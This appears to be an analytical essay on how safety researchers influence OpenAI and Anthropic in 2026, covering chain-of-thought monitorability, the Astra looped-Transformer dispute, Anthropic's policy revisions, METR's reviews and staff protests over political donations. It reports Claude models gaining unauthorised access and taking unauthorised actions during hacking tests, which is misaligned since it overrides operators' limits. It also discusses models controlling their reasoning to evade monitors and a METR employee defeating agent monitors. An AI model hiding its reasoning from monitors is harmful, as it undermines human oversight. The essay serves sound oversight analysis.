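OpenAI found that it had made the same kind of mistake in training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its staff had built a system to detect when graders read chains of thought and used it to scan past training runs. OpenAI saw no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It also let outsiders examine its evidence. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* drew on discussions with OpenAI staff and noted that the Anthropic error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

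Both companies deserve some credit for publishing these errors, which outsiders could hardly have discovered. The disclosures suggest that staff took the rule seriously enough to look for violations and report them. But for a while each company was breaking a rule that its researchers believed it was following. Shah's point that implementation is harder than finding the right idea applies here too, since somebody has to write the code that keeps the reasoning away from every grader and check that it still works after each change. A company that never ran such a scan might have looked more careful than OpenAI because it would have had no violations to disclose.

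### The technique behind Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth, or a looped Transformer, in its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra. A person familiar with Astra's development told the publication that the technique improved the model's performance but would make Astra and similar models reveal less of their thinking.

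An ordinary Transformer passes each token through its layers once, while a looped one sends its intermediate numbers through the same block of layers several times before writing a token. In the earlier example, a model that could do 100 steps per token had to write down two intermediate results to complete a 300-step task. If looping raises the limit to 200 steps, the model needs to write down only one. At 300, it doesn't have to write down any, so a monitor has no reasoning to read.

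Looped Transformers are commercially attractive. Studies have found that they can match standard Transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026). Customers had been complaining about the cost of frontier models, and Kahn noted that obscuring some of the reasoning also makes a model harder for rivals to copy.

Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that, if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines". Greenblatt wrote that it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He worried less about Astra, which seemed to use the technique sparingly, than about OpenAI or its competitors scaling it up. TNW (2026) noted that Pachocki and Greenblatt had both put their names to the 2025 paper.

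Pachocki replied within hours that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had said the report was very bad if true, called the clarification great news. Nanda said he wasn't too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but that the risk of a slippery slope to many more loops seemed "super bad". *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay that collected much of the dispute, includes both reactions.

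The Information may have overstated how much this technique mattered in Astra, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released the model on 3 September, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there. One test measured whether a model could follow instructions about how to write its reasoning. In chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can control its reasoning this well may also be able to keep a bad plan out of it.

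The Stack reported that OpenAI was confident that changes to the architecture had not caused the decline. Pachocki gave other reasons in an essay published on 6 September. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company has to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Korbak, who was by then at OpenAI and investigating the cause, found that Astra's control over its chain of thought had grown during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models.

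*Astra is hard to monitor* questioned this explanation because the drop was much larger than earlier trends predicted. It suggested that recurrent depth, accidental training pressure on the reasoning, or some other change in training might explain the rest. Outsiders can't settle this without more information about how OpenAI trained the model. If OpenAI is right, though, the norm's outlook is worse, because a company could avoid both looped architectures and putting training pressure on the chain of thought, and still lose much of its ability to monitor its models as they improve.

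### Talks about a shared limit

Staff at the companies had started discussing a stronger rule before the Astra report. By early August 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had proposed one in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. "Neuralese" is the usual nickname for reasoning a model does in numbers people can't read. Under his proposal, a company would test whether a model could carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after researchers had tried hard to draw that ability out. The company could use the model internally only if the model failed to do so. Companies could choose any architecture as long as their monitor worked.

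Hubinger's proposal has the advantage of targeting the danger itself. It also gives companies a reason to improve their monitoring, since a better monitor would let them use a more capable model. He suggested that companies might begin by issuing a joint statement or supporting government action.

A critic in the same discussion argued for limiting architectures as well. By the time a company can run Hubinger's test, the critic said, it has spent a fortune on the model, and the staff who built it want to use it. They will argue about how hard the testers should have tried to draw out sabotage, or claim that a small fix has solved the problem. Hubinger answered that it would be easier to get a bad architecture dropped from the next training run once researchers had clear evidence against it. The critic doubted that the evidence would arrive in time. A new architecture might make little difference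 at first but cause unreadable reasoning to improve faster with each generation, and the company might depend on the architecture by the time anyone was sure.

The critic's argument is stronger for architectures than for most safety measures. OpenAI restored an older GPT-4o in about a day, but replacing a frontier model's architecture means retraining the model. But the two proposals are compatible, and the reply suggested adopting both.

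The Astra report made these discussions public. Korbak wrote that he would love frontier companies to commit to never training a frontier-scale model whose reasoning people could not monitor. His colleague Jasmine Wang, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, called for a standard across several companies. Micah Carroll, who worked on OpenAI's preparedness for self-improving AI, wanted shared bounds on monitorability so that nobody would be tempted to race.

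Balesni had been coordinating work on such commitments with people at other companies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that Balesni had done this in discussion with board members and senior executives, and understood that senior people at the company supported it. They denied leaking the Astra story and said the leak had undermined their work on limits between companies. That is plausible, since a competitor that believed OpenAI had already abandoned readable reasoning would have less reason to promise to keep its own. But the leak also led the chief scientist to state publicly roughly how deep Astra's computation was, and outsiders can now compare that figure with later statements.

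Not everyone at OpenAI wanted such a commitment. Joshua Achiam thought the chain of thought was too fragile to support long-term safety and that it made no sense to treat its readability as a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool's eventual failure is not a good reason to break it early when nothing can replace it. Shavit's argument is stronger for the next year or two, but Achiam's objection is a good reason for the companies to agree to protect more than readable reasoning.

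A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research proposed a more modest arrangement in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). Companies would report how many steps their models can do in sequence without writing anything readable, a measure that Google DeepMind had suggested. The reports would cover powerful internal prototypes as well as released models, and outside evaluators would verify the figures, partly by interviewing employees. Each company would also publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability. The proposal would not forbid looped Transformers, but it would let a competitor check how far OpenAI had gone without relying on a leak and a reply on social media.

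In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that those three companies, along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI, had signed a plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Neither announcement established a known limit on unmonitorable architectures. In their October letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni still asked OpenAI to support employees who were trying to arrange one.

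OpenAI made its own promise in Astra's system card, saying it would not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to demonstrate that its models were aligned. It did not say what the limit was, so a critic could not show that a future model had crossed it. The Superalignment team had the same difficulty with the 20% of compute it had been promised.

### What the rule cost

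Until 2026, companies gave up very little by following the norm. Leaving the chain of thought out of scoring during training takes no extra computing power, and hiding it from users protected a trade secret. Executives who didn't care about monitoring might therefore have made the same choice.

Some company leaders clearly did care about being able to monitor models' reasoning, but it isn't obvious that junior researchers persuaded them. Pachocki was an author of the March 2025 experiment and says that OpenAI saw the importance of monitoring when it first developed reasoning models. In the online discussion of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a commenter recalled that many people at OpenAI had wanted to avoid putting training pressure on the reasoning for safety reasons. The commenter thought that perhaps five or ten people at Google DeepMind had favoured process-based training, also for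 safety reasons. Safety staff seem to have contributed more by making the norm practical, through the tests, the system card sections and the scans for accidental grading, than by changing their leaders' minds.

Recurrent depth meant that companies had to give up more to follow the norm, and OpenAI chose to use some recurrence. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. If a company could have halved its computing costs but accepted a much smaller saving, that would be good evidence of its commitment to the norm. But looped models may be difficult to train at a large scale, which would have kept the depth low whatever the safety staff wanted. OpenAI has not published how much performance or computing power it gave up.

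OpenAI measured the decline in monitorability and published it, as the 2025 paper had asked, then released Astra, its most capable model, anyway. OpenAI justified the release by saying that Astra was better aligned than Sol and that the company had added monitoring of the model's tool use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

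That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the number of flags also depends on how much misbehavior the monitor catches. If Sol and Astra each misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 90 of Sol's cases but only 45 of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since OpenAI's monitors also read the model's actions, and Korbak said that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions still worked reliably. But OpenAI was using a monitor to argue that Astra was safe to release while reporting that Astra was harder to monitor.

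## Anthropic, where safety researchers hold senior posts

At Anthropic, some researchers worried about AI have also been decision-makers since the company's founding, an overlap also found among the monitorability paper's authors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has worked on the risks of AI since 2016. His cofounder Jared Kaplan became the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, which meant that he and Amodei shared the final say on safeguards.

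When Amodei delays a model, he is using formal authority, so the delay alone isn't evidence that his safety staff have informal influence. They may find him easier to persuade than OpenAI's researchers found Altman. But he may also have made the same decision without them, which is unusually hard to rule out at Anthropic.

### The founders' exit from OpenAI

Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research when he left in December 2020. Several colleagues left around the same time, including his sister Daniela, vice-president of safety and policy; Jack Clark, policy director; and Tom Brown, lead author on the paper that introduced GPT-3. They and others founded Anthropic in 2021.

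Amodei rejected the common explanation that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they objected to its partnership with Microsoft. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he pointed out that he had helped commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said that the group had its own view of how to develop AI cautiously, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. Benjamin Mann, another cofounder, said in a 2025 podcast interview that safety had not felt like OpenAI's top priority when the company had to choose. He said that Altman used to talk about balancing three "tribes", for safety, research and the start-up, which Mann thought was the wrong approach.

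By then both men were running a rival that recruits on its reputation for safety, so they had a reason to remember the split as a matter of principle. OpenAI's announcement in December 2020 was friendly. OpenAI wrongly predicted that the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research.

In Hirschman's terms, this was an exit by people whose voice had stopped influencing decisions, and it had larger effects than any of the 2024 resignations. Leike joined an existing company, while the Amodeis founded one where they would make the decisions. As Hirschman's theory would predict, OpenAI lost some of its most senior advocates of caution at once. The exit also led to another company competing to build powerful AI.

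Amodei (2026) defends that trade in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and competitive pressure leads other companies to copy it. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

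If this is right, researchers can influence a company by refusing to work there. This is plausible because frontier AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of people. But Amodei names no practice that spread this way, and the strategy presumably works best for practices that require little sacrifice. He also concedes that it works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

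### The first Claude and Mythos Preview

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, more than half a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not release it until March 2023. *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay the company published that month, explains that Anthropic chose to use Claude for safety research first because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It began offering Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

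The decision meant giving up a chance to release a chatbot before ChatGPT, which became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. Anthropic didn't know how valuable that chance was. Few people in 2022 expected a chatbot to be so popular, and many at OpenAI didn't either. Anthropic was also a small research company then, without much of a sales operation. Any benefit from the decision was short-lived, because OpenAI set off the race in November anyway.

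I can't be established from the public record who argued for holding Claude back.

Nobody involved has published an account of the debate, so it is unclear whether researchers persuaded the founders or the founders had already decided.

Researchers' work mattered more visibly in April 2026, when Anthropic declined to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. Its leaders used their own judgement, and had a concrete reason in the results of the company's hacking tests.

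A limited launch also suits a company that is short of chips, and a model too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of attention. By November 2026, Anthropic was offering one underlying model in two versions. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5.2, which had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research had to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Safety staff probably find it easier to win a restriction that the company can turn into a product than one that only costs money.

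### The 2026 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The third version, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic separated the measures it would take alone from those it recommended to the whole industry, and moved some of the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations. According to Time magazine, the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

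Kaplan told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors kept going. The company also argued that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could achieve the strongest security alone. To replace the commitment it had dropped, it promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

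Kaplan's argument is partly reasonable, since a pause by one of several closely matched companies mostly changes which of them is ahead. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing is inconvenient, and Anthropic withdrew this one as its models were approaching the abilities that had worried its founders.

Little is known about objections inside Anthropic. The best-documented reservations came from Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the revision. He told Time that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had spent years promoting such policies before joining the company, was one of the revision's main defenders. He argued publicly that the old commitments had created bad incentives, and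 accepted significant responsibility for the change.

People who had long worried about AI wrote and defended the revision, so it was not simply a defeat of safety staff by commercial staff. A researcher who disagreed with them could not easily say they had failed to understand the risk. She would have had to argue that they had weighed it badly, which is much harder to prove.

The revision also took away an argument that junior researchers could use even with leaders who disagreed with them. Under the 2023 policy, a researcher who thought that safeguards had fallen behind could point to a written promise and ask why the company was still training. Under the new one, she has to convince the leaders, who may well listen, that the risk is significant and that Anthropic is far enough ahead to slow down.

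### Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026, 15 days before the company published the revision. He had worked on sycophancy and on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and he planned to study poetry after leaving. In a letter posted on X, he warned that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to act on their values, including at Anthropic, where he said staff faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most.

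Sharma may have known that the revision was coming, but in his letter he did not mention the policy, name a decision he opposed, or ask Anthropic to do anything. His complaint was even vaguer than Leike's, so Anthropic could not have satisfied him by changing course on any particular point. There is no sign that his resignation delayed the revision.

Sharma wrote in the letter that he was proud of his recent work on internal transparency mechanisms, which he hoped would help the company live up to its values. So at least one senior safety researcher believed that good intentions at the top were not enough, and that Anthropic needed a system for noticing when it drifted from them.

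### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay

A more pointed resignation followed in early September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon worked on making models more capable, so he was not on the safety staff.

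Two people still at Anthropic at the time publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models' thinking, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees at AI companies tended to be more concerned.

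Within days, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He wrote that he had become convinced of this over the previous few months, partly because of how quickly AI had been advancing since the summer. He also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic.

*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's post, and says the chief executives' calls for a slowdown then increased it. Anthropic had already announced at the end of August that it would say more about pacing "in the coming weeks" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), so Amodei would very probably have published something like his essay without Coxon's resignation. Coxon may have affected the essay's timing or the size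 of its audience.

The company had other reasons to reconsider that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems or took unauthorised actions online during hacking tests. It attributes them to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic paused training of its unreleased models for several weeks afterwards. Such incidents can change a chief executive's mind on their own, or they can make him listen to staff who had been giving the same warning for years.

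### METR's reviews

METR gave a view from outside Anthropic's management, though its access varied a great deal. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside the company trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first assessment of its kind at a frontier AI company and reports that the employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

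On 20 October, METR published a broader judgement on Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

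This is weak reassurance because it depends on the models' limited abilities, which will improve. It doesn't show whether Anthropic's safeguards would contain a more capable model. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light, because METR based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers kept all their conclusions, which is to the company's credit given what they had written.

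Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement that month, giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic gave up its veto over the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers still have to trust METR for much of the argument, as they once had to trust Anthropic.

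METR used its freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A company's leaders might prefer a convenient answer to a borderline question like this.

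Before any of these three reports came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be one. Gyges's reasons were that METR had too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke its authority, and that METR had disclosed strong social ties between some of its employees and people at AI companies. METR's later criticism counts against the suggestion that these ties would make it lenient. The point about authority still holds, because METR cannot stop a training run and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

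If Anthropic's leaders, safety staff and outside assessors all come from the same small community, they may share the same blind spots even when they are honest with one another.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided to require better alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Outsiders who steal the weights can run the model without any of Anthropic's safeguards.

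Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the six-week delay. He called it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei would extend the delay if necessary.

Besides the delay, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the pause would last until the company's filters for misuse improved, and that Anthropic had also limited its internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing.

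Amodei was also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. That is about four times as many people as OpenAI's Superalignment team had when the company closed it. Anthropic had already moved dozens of others in recent months. The transfers may matter more than the one-time delay, because the transferred employees can keep working on safety after January.

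The delay itself may barely slow dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought the group's model slightly underestimated the effect, but the figure is still far less than six weeks.

The gap is so large because Anthropic's other research continues. Suppose the November run would have produced a model in March, and the January run produces one in late April. In the extra weeks, researchers keep improving their training methods with smaller experiments, so the April model is better than the March model would have been. The company loses six weeks' use of a stronger model but keeps most of what it learns in the meantime.

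Amodei wrote in a footnote that this smaller-scale research would make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of two or three days out of 42. The two men may be measuring different things. The next Claude could easily reach customers several weeks later, even if AI in general becomes dangerous at almost the same time as before. Such forecasts also depend heavily on assumptions about how AI speeds up research, so the exact number deserves little weight.

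Slowing progress was not the delay's main stated purpose. The six-week delay could be worthwhile even if it doesn't postpone dangerous capabilities, as long as Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal. It will have achieved very little if security in January is about the same as in November. Outsiders can't yet tell which outcome is more likely.

Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. The aim is to slow the loop in which each model helps build a better successor. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

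Lifland expected the 14-day wait to matter more than the pretraining delay if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI takes over its own development. Lifland estimated that the wait would then postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It uses the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so it does not independently confirm Lifland's result. The paper attributes the small effect to researchers continuing to work with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

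Critics found this inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. The wait gains two to five weeks, far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped in his September essay pacing might provide. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

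### Who or what caused the delay

Amodei presented the delay as proactive, and his account is more believable because commercial pressure mostly favored releasing the model. But other explanations are possible. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Coxon spoke at the protest. Amodei also wanted Congress to pass a law based on his principles, and being seen to follow them first would help his case.

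The shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or they may not have expected the delay to cost much. The rise may also have had little to do with the delay, since rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating that weekend.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were only a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably blow the whistle. The possibility of whistleblowing gives staff influence even when they do nothing, because an executive who publicly announces restraint knows that hundreds of employees can see whether it is happening.

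METR's October review may also have contributed. METR found that the case for safety rested on limited capabilities, and within weeks Anthropic decided that its alignment and security were not good enough for a more capable model. But Anthropic's leaders could have seen the same problem themselves, and Amodei did not mention the review when he explained the delay.

No public account describes a researcher asking for the delay or an executive resisting it. Safety staff may have proposed it in October and spent a month persuading Amodei, or he may have proposed it himself.

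### Dissent under leaders who agree

A safety researcher at Anthropic doesn't have to convince the person in charge that the danger is real, which is the hardest part of many arguments at other companies. Shah recalled that arguments had changed few minds at Google DeepMind. At Anthropic, Hubinger could write in public that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and this differed little from what its chief executive believed. That openness is valuable because outsiders learned more about the state of alignment research from his short post than from many company reports.

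The same agreement about the risk makes it easy for a warning to change nothing. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's account of the danger but stayed at the company whose conduct Coxon had condemned. Amodei, Kaplan and Clark signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement in which staff at several companies asked for ways to slow AI development. With Amodei, the chief executive, among the signatories, it is unclear whom the employees were petitioning. He can sincerely agree with everything they say about the risk and still continue development because he thinks a less careful company would otherwise build the technology first.

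That argument is hard for a junior researcher to answer. Evidence that a model is more dangerous than the company believed can be used to argue both for stopping and for making sure Anthropic builds it first. To change the decision, a researcher has to show that Anthropic's participation makes things worse overall, which no test of a model can establish.

Hirschman's third term, loyalty, helps explain why such a person might stay and say little. Loyal members put off leaving because they hope the organisation will correct itself, and staying may make their complaints more effective. But someone who trusts the leaders may also assume they have already considered her objection. People who reject Anthropic's whole strategy probably never apply, or leave as Coxon did, so broad agreement among those who remain is weak evidence that the strategy is right.

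Some disagreement clearly exists out of public view. Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. METR's embedded assessors are well placed to find out more, since Charnock and colleagues list interviews and questionnaires among the methods open to such evaluators. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that assessors take serious unresolved concerns to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A researcher's warning could then reach that body even if executives had already heard it and decided to continue.

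January will test the staff's influence better than November did. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with Anthropic's progress on safety and security. If the security team then tells him that the weights are still too easy to steal, while OpenAI is pulling ahead and shareholders are asking about the next model, he will have to choose between the team's advice and a strategy that works best when Anthropic is in the lead.

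## Staff objections to the OpenAI president's political donations in 2026

Researchers at Anthropic work for a chief executive who shares much of their worry about AI. At OpenAI in 2026, some researchers were arguing with the company's president, Greg Brockman, who was helping to pay for a campaign against politicians who wanted to regulate AI. He and his wife, Anna, had pledged $50 million to a political group called Leading the Future, and had paid $25 million of it by June, when he told staff he had no plans to give more.

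No safety framework covers how an executive spends his own money, so the staff had no procedure to invoke. They could only try to persuade or embarrass Brockman, or suggest they might leave. Much of the argument took place on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and journalists later obtained some of the messages.

### Leading the Future and the $50 million pledge

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give it to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It launched in August 2025 to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Fortune (2025) reported that it would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, led by the political operatives Josh Vlasto, who had worked for Democrats, and Zac Moffatt, who had worked for Republicans. The group says it supports federal rules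 for AI and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*).

The Brockmans each gave the group $12.5 million in 2025, according to federal records cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. They each gave the same amount to a super PAC supporting Donald Trump. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the couple had never before made political donations on anywhere near this scale.

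The other half of the pledge was due in 2026. Leading the Future told the New York Times in February that the money would arrive in the first quarter, but it had not arrived by the end of the second, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember running for Congress. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. The group spent about $8.2 million opposing him. Groups that favoured AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him, and he narrowly lost his primary that June.

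### Why staff objected

The Wall Street Journal reported that some OpenAI employees saw Brockman's donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Safety researchers had a particular reason to object, because laws like the RAISE Act could strengthen their position in a dispute about a launch, and their company's president was helping to fund an effort to defeat a politician who had written one.

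The campaign's methods made matters worse. Leading the Future's sister organisation, Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose its donors. In May 2026 a journalist revealed that a marketing agency working for Build American AI had offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Obsolete also described a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future said it had not known about this and that the contractor's work had ended.

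OpenAI insisted that Brockman was acting for himself, but people in Washington were not convinced. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist there, told OpenAI staff online that congressional offices would say "OpenAI wants" when describing what Leading the Future wanted. Researchers who favoured regulation therefore worked for a company that many lawmakers believed opposed it.

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had also advised on setting up the group. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quoted a text message in which Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, named OpenAI as one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given money. The message is weak evidence of a secret corporate donation, because Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. It more strongly suggests that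 even people inside the operation didn't separate Brockman from his company.

Staff pressed Lehane about this at a tense meeting in May. They wanted OpenAI to clarify its relationship with the super PAC.

### The Slack messages of June 2026

Lovely (2026) reported for Semafor, in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave employees a preview of the company's answer on 1 June. In that statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had never donated to a super PAC, that it did not direct Leading the Future, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It condemned astroturfing (faking grassroots support) but did not directly accuse Leading the Future of it.

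This met the request staff had made in May, and some of them were pleased. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked a lot of what he had heard about the super PAC. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, was glad to have something to show congressional staff.

But the statement did nothing about the donations. In the Slack discussion, staff said researchers might leave for Anthropic, and this argument drew 24 reactions. Kwon replied to the objections, so at least one senior executive had seen them. Within days of the statement, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had been running anonymous accounts on X for it, a practice close to what OpenAI had just condemned.

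Brockman wrote to staff himself on 11 June. He said he felt terrible that Leading the Future kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He wrote that he had been thinking hard about how to "turn the ship", and that he and Anna had "no plans to donate more at this time".

His last three words left him free to change his mind. He told only his staff, and the public learned of the decision only when the New York Times reported it on 30 September. A super PAC influences politicians partly through the money they expect it to spend, so for most of the summer Leading the Future could still benefit from a pledge that Brockman had privately stopped honouring. Candidates could see from its filings that the second $25 million was late, but they could not see that he had decided against giving it.

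### Why a possible move to Anthropic mattered

Kwon could take the argument about Anthropic seriously without sharing his colleagues' politics. An executive who agrees with Leading the Future about regulation may still decide that the group isn't worth losing researchers over.

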